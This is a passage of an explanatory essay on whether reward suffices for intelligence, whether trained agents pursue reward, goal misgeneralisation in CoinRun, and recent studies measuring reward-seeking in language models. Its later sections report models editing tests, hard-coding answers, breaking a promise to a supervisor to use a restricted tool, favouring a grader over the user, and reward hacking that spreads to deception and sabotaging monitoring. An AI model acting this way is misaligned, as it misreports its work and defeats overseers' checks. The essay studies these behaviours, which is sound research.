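The designer can avoid this limit of weighted sums by using a different scalar reward. If the reward at the end of each delivery is the lower of the two scores, the third policy earns 4 and the others earn 0.

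A University of Edinburgh lecture reports a further limit, which applies to Markov rewards, meaning rewards that depend only on the current situation and action. Suppose an agent has to open two doors in turn and may use either hand, as long as it uses the same one for both. Let r₁ and r₂ be the rewards at the two doors, with L and R for the hands. The two acceptable policies together earn

$$[r_1(L)+r_2(L)] + [r_1(R)+r_2(R)]$$

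and the two unacceptable ones, which switch hands, together earn

$$[r_1(L)+r_2(R)] + [r_1(R)+r_2(L)]$$

These totals are equal, so no Markov reward can make both acceptable policies better than both unacceptable ones. But if the agent's state includes which hand it used first, the designer can reward it for using the same hand at the second door.

Strict priorities are harder to capture with a scalar reward. Suppose a designer wants the robot never to accept extra risk of an accident to go faster. If the penalty for an accident is 1,000 and the reward for going faster is 1, the robot will still accept an extra risk of 1 in 2,000, because the expected loss is only 0.5. A larger penalty lowers the acceptable risk, but no single penalty enforces the priority in every environment. Vamplew and colleagues are right that a scalar can't represent such preferences in general, though it is less clear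 that intelligence requires them.

Vamplew and colleagues also argue that an agent with separate rewards can adapt faster when its goals change. If it has learned how much time and energy each route takes, it can choose a new route as soon as energy becomes more important. An agent that has observed only a combined score may have to learn again. This is a good reason to record the rewards separately. But an agent maximising a single reward over a lifetime of changing demands might also learn to keep such records, and Vamplew and colleagues accept that an agent could in theory derive its own internal rewards. They reply that designing several rewards directly is more practical, which is a weaker claim than the one in their title.

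Sutton told AIhub that he would keep the idea that reward is a single number as his "null hypothesis" for as long as he could. He thinks people who weigh a good job against a good home life are choosing between ways of getting one underlying reward.

### The kitchen robot

In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) considers the whole approach too reductive. He compares it to *Homo economicus*, the model of people as maximisers of wealth, and to behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour by past reinforcement.

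Silver and his co-authors imagined a kitchen robot whose only reward was for cleanliness. They argued that to maximise this reward, the robot would need perception, memory, language and even the social skills to encourage children to make less mess. Glukhov answers that the robot might instead destroy the utensils and get rid of the family. Its designers would have to add constraints, and the knowledge in those constraints would come from people.

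I̶t is a serious objection to building the robot, but a weaker one to the hypothesis.

A robot that could remove everyone from a house would need perception, planning and probably some social skill, so the reward would have produced these abilities as well as a disastrous use of them. Vamplew and colleagues raise a similar worry about another of the paper's examples, an agent rewarded for collecting round pebbles. They compare it to the thought experiment of a machine that turns all available resources into paperclips.

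Glukhov's examples from economics are a stronger objection. He argues that typical innovators can expect little or no reward for their work, yet some people innovate anyway. A defender can add "calling" or "personal fulfilment" to the reward, but then we can no longer identify what these people are maximising. We can make a reward fit any behaviour by assigning 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to anything else. Finding a reward that fits is therefore no evidence that it produced the behaviour, as Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies.

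### Brains that learn from several signals

The best evidence for the hypothesis would be animals that learned everything from one reward signal. But Vamplew and colleagues cite a model by Steven Byrnes in which the brain's dopamine system carries three kinds of signal: errors in predicting reward for basic goals, errors in predicting reward for carrying out movements, and error signals for supervised learning, in which a system learns from the correct answer. In this model, much of the brain learns from something other than the main reward.

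A part of an agent can contribute most to reward when it is trained for accuracy rather than to maximise reward. If the training of an actor-critic system favoured the critic's highest predictions instead of its most accurate ones, the critic would learn to overestimate reward and would be useless to the actor.

This answers the objection only if the hypothesis allows such parts. A reader's comment under Roitblat's article defends the hypothesis by arguing that survival and reproduction shaped the learning mechanisms animals inherit. "Reward" then covers selection over generations as well as learning within a lifetime. But if selection over generations counts, we already know from human beings that it can produce intelligence, and the hypothesis adds little. If only learning within a lifetime counts, the claim is more interesting, but brains are not clear evidence for it.

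Artificial systems raise the same issue. Designers keep a replay buffer because agents score higher with it, so reward influenced the design even though no gradient from the reward created the buffer. Someone who counts the designers' choices as part of reward maximisation is also counting a great deal of human intelligence.

### Can the hypothesis fail?

If every helpful component counts as part of a good enough algorithm, no list of components can refute the hypothesis. When an agent fails, a defender can say that the algorithm was too weak or the environment too simple. Whether this makes the hypothesis empty depends on which version is at issue:

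| Version | Do added components count against it? | What would count against it? |
|---|---|---|
| In a rich environment, the best policy for a simple reward uses the ability | No | Showing that an agent can earn as much reward without the ability |
| Some algorithm can learn the ability from reward and interaction | Only if every possible algorithm needs outside knowledge | A proof that none can; the failure of one algorithm is weak evidence |
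| A specified algorithm will learn the ability with fixed inputs and computing power | Yes, if designers add them after it fails | The ability does not appear |

Only the last version is easy to test. Researchers would have to settle on the algorithm before they see the result and exclude data that already demonstrate the ability.

Roitblat makes a related charge that the argument is circular, because the paper treats intelligence as the ability to achieve goals and measures success by reward. Sutton comes close to conceding this when he tells AIhub that a general ability to maximise reward makes an agent intelligent "almost by definition". The charge is less convincing for particular abilities, such as language or object recognition. We can test for these without mentioning reward, so whether training on reward produces them is a factual question.

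### Rewards from experience

Silver and Sutton later argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that agents should learn mainly from long streams of their own experience, with rewards based on the measured consequences of their actions instead of an expert's judgement of those actions beforehand. A health assistant's reward might depend on a user's resting heart rate, and a language tutor's on exam results.

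They still suggest that one such signal, maximised very effectively, could produce broad intelligence. But they acknowledge that a single fixed signal doesn't seem to let users reliably steer an agent. They propose another component, a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs one number as the reward. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. The user's satisfaction would then help adjust the combination.

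The agent would still maximise a scalar, so Silver and Sutton have not given up the original idea. They even suggest treating the user's feedback as the overall reward and the adjustable network as a means of maximising it. However, *Welcome to the Era of Experience* only sketches the method. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, a blog post written in response, objects that the paper does not specify which observations should become rewards or which should take priority when they conflict. A late-night walk, for example, adds steps but cuts into sleep. Vamplew and colleagues' question about how to trade off aims therefore still needs an answer, but it now applies to the reward network.

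Silver and Sutton have both continued in this direction. According to *Era of Experience* (2026), Silver has left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which reportedly raised around a billion dollars in its first funding round. Sutton presented an architecture called Oak in 2025. Uzwyshyn describes an Oak agent as building features from experience and using them to set itself subtasks, which lead to new skills and models for planning. Sutton evidently thinks his hypothesis is compatible with an agent having many objectives, provided that the agent creates them itself.

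### What could suffice and what did

Reward could be enough to produce an ability even if a particular system acquired that ability another way. The McGill slides credit major recent advances in language to predicting the next word in large collections of text, and suggest that richer language may emerge from maximising reward. If that is right, reward could be enough for language even though today's language models first learned it by predicting text.

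Roitblat makes a similar point with an example from the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin. The spaces between the arches of St Mark's in Venice were an unavoidable result of using arches. Artists decorated them afterwards, and the building now looks as if it was designed around them. An ability that now earns reward may likewise have come from something other than reward. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B already had a habit of writing Python before random rewards strengthened it.

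Reward can also help explain a particular behaviour even if it could never produce general intelligence. In Nautiyal's experiment, for example, the bonus helped cause the model to use a nonsense word. Neither result shows whether a trained agent is trying to obtain reward, and the AI researcher Alex Turner has argued that we should not assume it is.

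## Do trained agents pursue reward itself?

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) defines a reward optimiser as an agent that earns a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward over completing its task when it can have only one. A robot that has learned to put rubbish in a bin would fit the definition if it preferred to press the button that delivers its reward and leave the rubbish on the floor. Turner argues that we should not expect deep reinforcement learning to turn capable agents into reward optimisers by default.

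Turner starts with what reward does in a policy-gradient update. When the robot earns reward for binning a can, the update might improve its recognition of rubbish and strengthen its tendency to pick rubbish up. The network may have no representation of reward, and the update works just as well without one. Turner suggests replacing "reward" with "cognition-updater", because the ordinary word implies something the agent likes.

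Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. Suppose the robot earns reward only at a certain goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room. Robots that aim at reward, at the goal or at red objects would all earn the same amount, so selection can't favour the one that aims at reward. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals whose aim is genetic fitness.

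This answer removes a reason to expect reward optimisers, but it doesn't show what to expect instead, because selection can't favour the robot that aims at red objects either. Turner therefore needs a further claim about which aims a network learns first. He expects an agent to care about things like rubbish before it thinks about reward. If the agent later learns what the button does, he expects it to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the agent to press buttons instead of collecting rubbish. He allows that agents may also come to value reward to a lesser degree.

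Some theorems guarantee that learning ends in a reward-maximising policy. Value iteration, for example, carries the value of a large reward back to every state from which the agent could reach it. But for an agent that learns by acting, such guarantees typically require it to keep trying every action. Turner points out that an agent that did this in the real world would soon destroy itself.

### Running past the coin

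CoinRun, a platform game, provides the best-known evidence that agents can learn to pursue something other than what earns them reward. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents still ran skilfully to the right-hand end and generally ignored it.

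The reward function was correct, since it rewarded agents for collecting coins, as the designers wanted. This distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from reward hacking, in which an agent scores highly by an unintended route. The CoinRun agents instead scored badly in the changed levels.

The same researchers found several other mistaken goals. An agent that had always found cheese in the upper right corner of a maze kept going to that corner after they moved the cheese. Another, trained to reach a yellow diagonal line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. A third was trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys and earned reward only for opening chests. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

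The actor and the critic can learn different goals. In CoinRun, the critic gave high values to the end of a level whether or not a coin was visible. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent went through the wall all 114 times it reached it. So the critic, which was trained to predict reward, had learned to value the wall, while the actor had learned a simpler rule of moving right.

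The agent may have been seeking reward and mistakenly expected to find it on the right. Its behaviour alone can't rule this out, although nothing suggests that this small network represented reward. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to change what the agent believes about reward and see whether it behaves differently. That is hard with a network that only plays CoinRun, but possible with a language model.

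Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

A designer who doesn't know what the agent might confuse with its goal can't choose such levels by hand. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training agents to minimise their worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between an agent's return in a level and the best possible return there. Suppose the coin is somewhere unusual in one level out of a hundred. An agent that always runs right loses at most 10 points in that level, or 0.1 on average across all levels, and ordinary training may stop before correcting such a small loss. The agent's regret in the unusual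 level could be as high as 10, so training to minimise the worst regret concentrates on that level. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can survive approximate training on average return but not training on worst-case regret. In its grid-world tests, current regret-based methods were more robust, though they did not always find the policy that minimises worst-case regret.

### Goals left over from earlier training

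The latest training reward may also be a poor guide to an agent's goals if the agent trained on something else before. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then trained 96 of them on a second goal. They tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes it had never seen.

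Each training maze had contained only one object, so no reward had depended on choosing between two. The agents' choices were still fairly consistent. Each object can be given a single score, with higher scores for objects the agent is more likely to choose. When the scores are calculated from some of the pairs, they correctly predict which object the agent will choose more often in about 90 per cent of the other pairs.

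After an agent was trained on a second goal, the features of its first goal kept some of their value. If the goals shared a feature, that feature became more valuable, and the new feature gained less than it would have otherwise. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which each feature has a value that training adjusts. In a simplified version, all features start with a value of 0, and an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training raises the values of a goal's two features equally until they total 4.

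Training on a red cross then brings red and cross to 2 each. If the next goal is a red diamond, red already contributes 2 of the required 4, so training adds 1 to red and 1 to diamond. This leaves red at 3, cross at 2 and diamond at 1. The agent would choose a red cross, with a total of 5, over a red diamond, with a total of 4, even though only the diamond earned reward in its latest training. If the two stages were reversed, it would prefer the diamond.

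Real networks favour some features over others. Shape tended to matter more than colour in these experiments, but the agent that chose the yellow gem relied on colour. We can't yet say in general which features an agent will learn to rely on, even in a maze.

### Agents that might aim at reward after all

Turner's essay is narrower than its title suggests. In 2023 he added a note that it concerns model-free policy-gradient methods, such as PPO. Other kinds of agent may be more closely tied to reward.

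A Q-learning agent takes the action with the highest estimated return, so in a weak sense it acts to get reward. A planning program like AlphaZero comes closer, because it searches for moves that lead to a predicted win. But both pursue whatever has a high estimated value, even if it doesn't bring reward. For example, a planner that used the CoinRun critic would have planned routes to the wall, because that critic assigned a high value to reaching it.

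An agent with a memory can learn to respond to reward as it acts, even if a policy-gradient method trained it. Suppose it must repeatedly choose between two levers. One pays out 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and before each pull there is a 5 per cent chance that they swap. If the agent starts certain that the left lever is better, a single failure should lower its confidence to about 83 per cent, and a second failure to 49 per cent. The best policy therefore switches levers after two failures.

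A network that receives its past payouts as an input can learn this rule over many swaps and then adapt to new swaps without further training. Its actions depend directly on the rewards it receives, unlike those of the racing agent Sophy. It is less clear whether the agent aims at payouts or at finding the better lever, because payouts are also its evidence about which lever is better.

Even if an agent doesn't aim at reward, its reward can help predict what it will do. Designers compare training settings and saved agents, and they drop the ones that score badly. If they test levels with the coin in the middle, they will discard an agent that runs past it. Reward therefore predicts behaviour well in the situations that designers train on and test, and less well elsewhere.

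### Reward as evidence

Philosophers face a similar problem with people and animals. *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) describes two roles that reward is supposed to play. Reward has to be a signal that the brain uses to update its expectations, and it must be simple enough to be innate, such as the response to food. It is also supposed to be what the agent is trying to achieve.

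If we pursue the reward signal itself, then science and love are only means of producing it, and the ideal life would be wireheading, which means triggering the signal directly, for instance by pressing a button. Most people would regard that as a disorder. If reward is instead the achievement of our own goals, such as our children's wellbeing, we need to explain how we learned those goals, since learning seems to require a target already.

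De Font-Reaulx proposes that the two roles belong to different things. On this view, the mind tries to achieve a hidden quantity called basic value and uses reward signals as evidence about it, much as it uses the image on the retina to judge how far away an object is. The judgement is about the object's distance, not the image.

Suppose a mouse thinks an unfamiliar food is equally likely to be good or bad for it. Good food produces a pleasant signal 90 per cent of the time and bad food 30 per cent. A pleasant signal should raise the probability that the food is good from 50 to 75 per cent. But if the mouse sets off the signal with a lever wired to its brain, the signal would have come whatever the food was like, so the probability should stay at 50 per cent. An agent that reasons this way has nothing to gain from wireheading.

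The mouse doesn't need to calculate probabilities. De Font-Reaulx notes that ordinary tabular value learning also converges to the right values if the signal equals basic value on average. This learning fails if the signal is systematically misleading, as when sweetness is used as a proxy for healthy eating.

The proposal is mainly about natural agents, though de Font-Reaulx concludes, for AI safety, that a rational agent of this kind would not wirehead. This does not guarantee that existing systems won't. In Q-learning, reward is used to update the value estimate and also defines the quantity being estimated, and the update rule does not require the agent to treat reward as evidence of something else.

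### Cheating with and without a thought of reward

A language model learns about rewards, graders and training from text before reinforcement learning begins. This weakens Turner's expectation that an agent will acquire other aims before it can think about reward, though he noted in 2022 that he had not analysed this case. If reasoning about what the grader will reward raises the model's score, training can strengthen that reasoning from the start.

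Training on many kinds of task may add to this effect, as Turner also recognised. If a model trains equally on ten kinds of task, a habit of checking units helps only with the physics problems, but a habit of working out what the grader rewards can help with all ten. Working out what the user wants can also help with all ten, so varied training favours the habit of focusing on the grader only where the grader rewards something other than what the user wants.

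Some evidence suggests that current models represent their graders internally. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites two findings from Anthropic. In about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

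Many models also cheat on the tests that score them. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes models that hard-code the expected answers or interfere with the tests. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on an evaluation. Such cheating does not by itself show that the models pursue reward.

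But a model can learn to exploit its reward function without reasoning about reward. Rogero recounts how several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins, a habit that their training fully explains. OpenAI had trained a model to adopt a nerdy persona, and the reward model gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Those answers became more common, and some of them became training data for later models.

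Deliberate cheating is harder to interpret. Suppose a coding model can't fix a bug, so it edits the tests until they pass. It may be following a habit that training strengthened. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that always skips difficult tests without reasoning about reward. The coding model may instead regard passing the tests as its task, or it may be trying to satisfy whatever grades it.

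The model does not take control of the reward signal in any of these cases, whereas Turner's robot would do so by pressing the button. Defenders of his view can therefore accept that models cheat constantly and still deny that these models are reward optimisers.

Critics can reply that the line between pursuing a task and pursuing reward is not sharp. A model that is asked to make a program run faster and instead overwrites the timer has falsified a measurement that feeds directly into its reward. A model that aims for whatever the tests will accept is also closer to pursuing reward than one that tries to do what the user meant, so it poses some of the same dangers as a model that pursues reward itself.

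The model's written reasoning doesn't establish whether it pursues reward itself, either. Rogero cites a benchmark in which 72 per cent of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale, which often presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. Even if a model writes that an answer will earn more reward, it may only be using reward as a sign that the answer is correct.

Rogero also reproduces results from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The model reward hacked in 80 per cent of attempts with the original prompt, 70 per cent when asked not to reward hack, and 95 per cent when asked to use only methods that the task's designer had probably intended. Telling the model what the designers wanted evidently had little effect. Researchers would have to change the model's beliefs about reward to learn whether those beliefs had a greater effect.

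### Two copies with opposite beliefs

In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research defined a model as reward-seeking to the degree that it represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be a program that scores the model in training, scores it on a test, or monitors it in use.

The researchers finetuned each model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, that took a false claim for granted. The documents described what people or graders preferred but never showed an AI system acting on those preferences, so that the model could not simply copy the behaviour. The researchers used this method instead of the simpler one of stating the grader's preferences in the prompt because a model may disbelieve such a statement, or recognise it as a test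 and do what it thinks the testers want.

Suppose the documents imply that the grader rewards list comprehensions, which build a list in a single line of Python, over ordinary loops. If the model starts using more comprehensions, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too. To separate these, Højmark and colleagues finetuned two copies of the model. One learned that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and the other learned the reverse. With f for comprehensions, ¬f for loops, G for the grader and D for the opposing party, the grader gap is

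$$\text{grader gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where R is the share of answers that use comprehensions. If the first copy uses them in 80 per cent of its answers and the second in 30 per cent, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed users would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both parties would have a gap near zero.

The researchers averaged their results as differences in log-odds because the same change in percentage points is a larger proportional change in the odds when a behaviour is very rare or very common.

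They tested four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 model for capabilities, without safety training. The three features of coding style were the use of comprehensions, the choice between single and double quotation marks, and whether a program handles errors or stops when one occurs. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented European law. They finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of the three features, six pairs of parties and two opposite sets of beliefs.

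Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour rose from the early to the late checkpoints against all three other parties. The gaps in pairs without the grader, such as users against leadership, changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints had only become better at absorbing documents, we would expect those gaps to change too. The rise was clear on short Python problems and on a task that involved a promise, but it was weaker and less consistent on two other sets that the researchers examined closely, and they don't know why.

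### Keeping a promise to a supervisor

Coding style matters little, so Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. In one task, the model could finish its work only with a restricted editing tool, but to get the access it needed, it first had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. One copy of each checkpoint had learned that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

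| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When the late checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it broke fewer promises than the early one, even though the documents implied that leadership wanted the task completed. It had therefore not simply become more dishonest. In one transcript, which the researchers chose as a vivid example, the late checkpoint recalled that leadership condemned breaking a commitment, reasoned that the grader would run unit tests, then made the promise and used the tool anyway.

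Before this finetuning, the late checkpoint already broke the promise about 87 per cent of the time, so learning that the grader rewarded completion changed its behaviour much less than learning that the grader rewarded honesty, which had a large effect. This would make sense if the model had already learned to expect reward for finishing its tasks. The early checkpoint's rate fell well below its starting level under both beliefs, probably because all the documents drew attention to honesty.

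In a second test, the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified a regulatory report. The late checkpoint's behaviour again depended far more on its beliefs about the grader.

### Checking the measurement

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose likely aims they knew. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please the grader, users and leadership respectively. On short Python problems, each version's gap favoured the party it was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to training too weak to overcome the original model's lean towards the grader.

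A more independent check used two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to reward hack by changing the test files in order to pass coding tasks. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 for the reward-hacking version. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15 points, and Redwood had the impression that the training had affected this model less. The invented documents never mentioned the exploits, so these models had apparently learned something broader than how to edit test files.

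The method still depends on synthetic beliefs that may not work like ordinary ones. Models did not always recall the documents during a task, and finetuning may have changed the models in ways nobody measured. The researchers adjusted their recipe extensively before it gave reliable results, so a gap of zero in a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the finetuning failed. The evidence of a rising trend comes from one training run, three features of coding style and two honesty tests, mostly on short tasks. It also concerns checkpoints without safety training, so we can't infer from it how often the released o3 would behave this way.

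The grader gap also can't distinguish a model that seeks the grader's approval for its own sake (terminal reward-seeking) from one that seeks it as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals (instrumental reward-seeking). Both follow the grader while it is evaluating them. They could behave very differently once the grader no longer has power over them, because an instrumental reward-seeker would then have no reason to seek its approval.

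The result is compatible with much of what Turner wrote. These checkpoints did not generally seize control of their reward, and a model might follow the grader because it takes the grader's standards to define the task. But it is hard to maintain that reward affects such models only as a past cause of their behaviour, because the models acted differently when the researchers changed what they believed about reward without rewarding anything.

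Another example comes close to Turner's test of whether an agent would choose reward over completing its task. A user asked a late checkpoint for an odd number, but a stray block of text indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4. The researchers selected this transcript too, so it shows that a model can make this choice but not how often that happens.

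### Telling the model that cheating is allowed

Reward hacking can also affect a model's behaviour outside the tasks where it learned to cheat. According to Rogero, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that learning to reward hack made a model much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks.

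Developers reduced the problem by telling the model in its training prompt that reward hacking is acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model can still hack and earn reward for it, but its instructions now permit this. Rogero describes the technique as more successful than other remedies developers have tried.

A policy-gradient update makes an action more likely given the prompt, and a network can change in more than one way to achieve this. If the prompt forbids cheating or doesn't mention it, the network might learn to cheat whenever cheating is rewarded, whereas if the prompt permits cheating, it might learn to do what the prompt allows. Both behaviours receive equal reward in training, much as running right and seeking the coin did in CoinRun, but they diverge when a later user wants honest work.

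This explanation is only a plausible guess, since Rogero says the reasons for the method's success are poorly understood. Højmark and colleagues also note that models trained with the method can still generalise badly. But if the wording of a prompt can change what a model learns from the same reward for the same hack, then predicting how the model will behave elsewhere requires knowing what it was told as well as what earned it reward.
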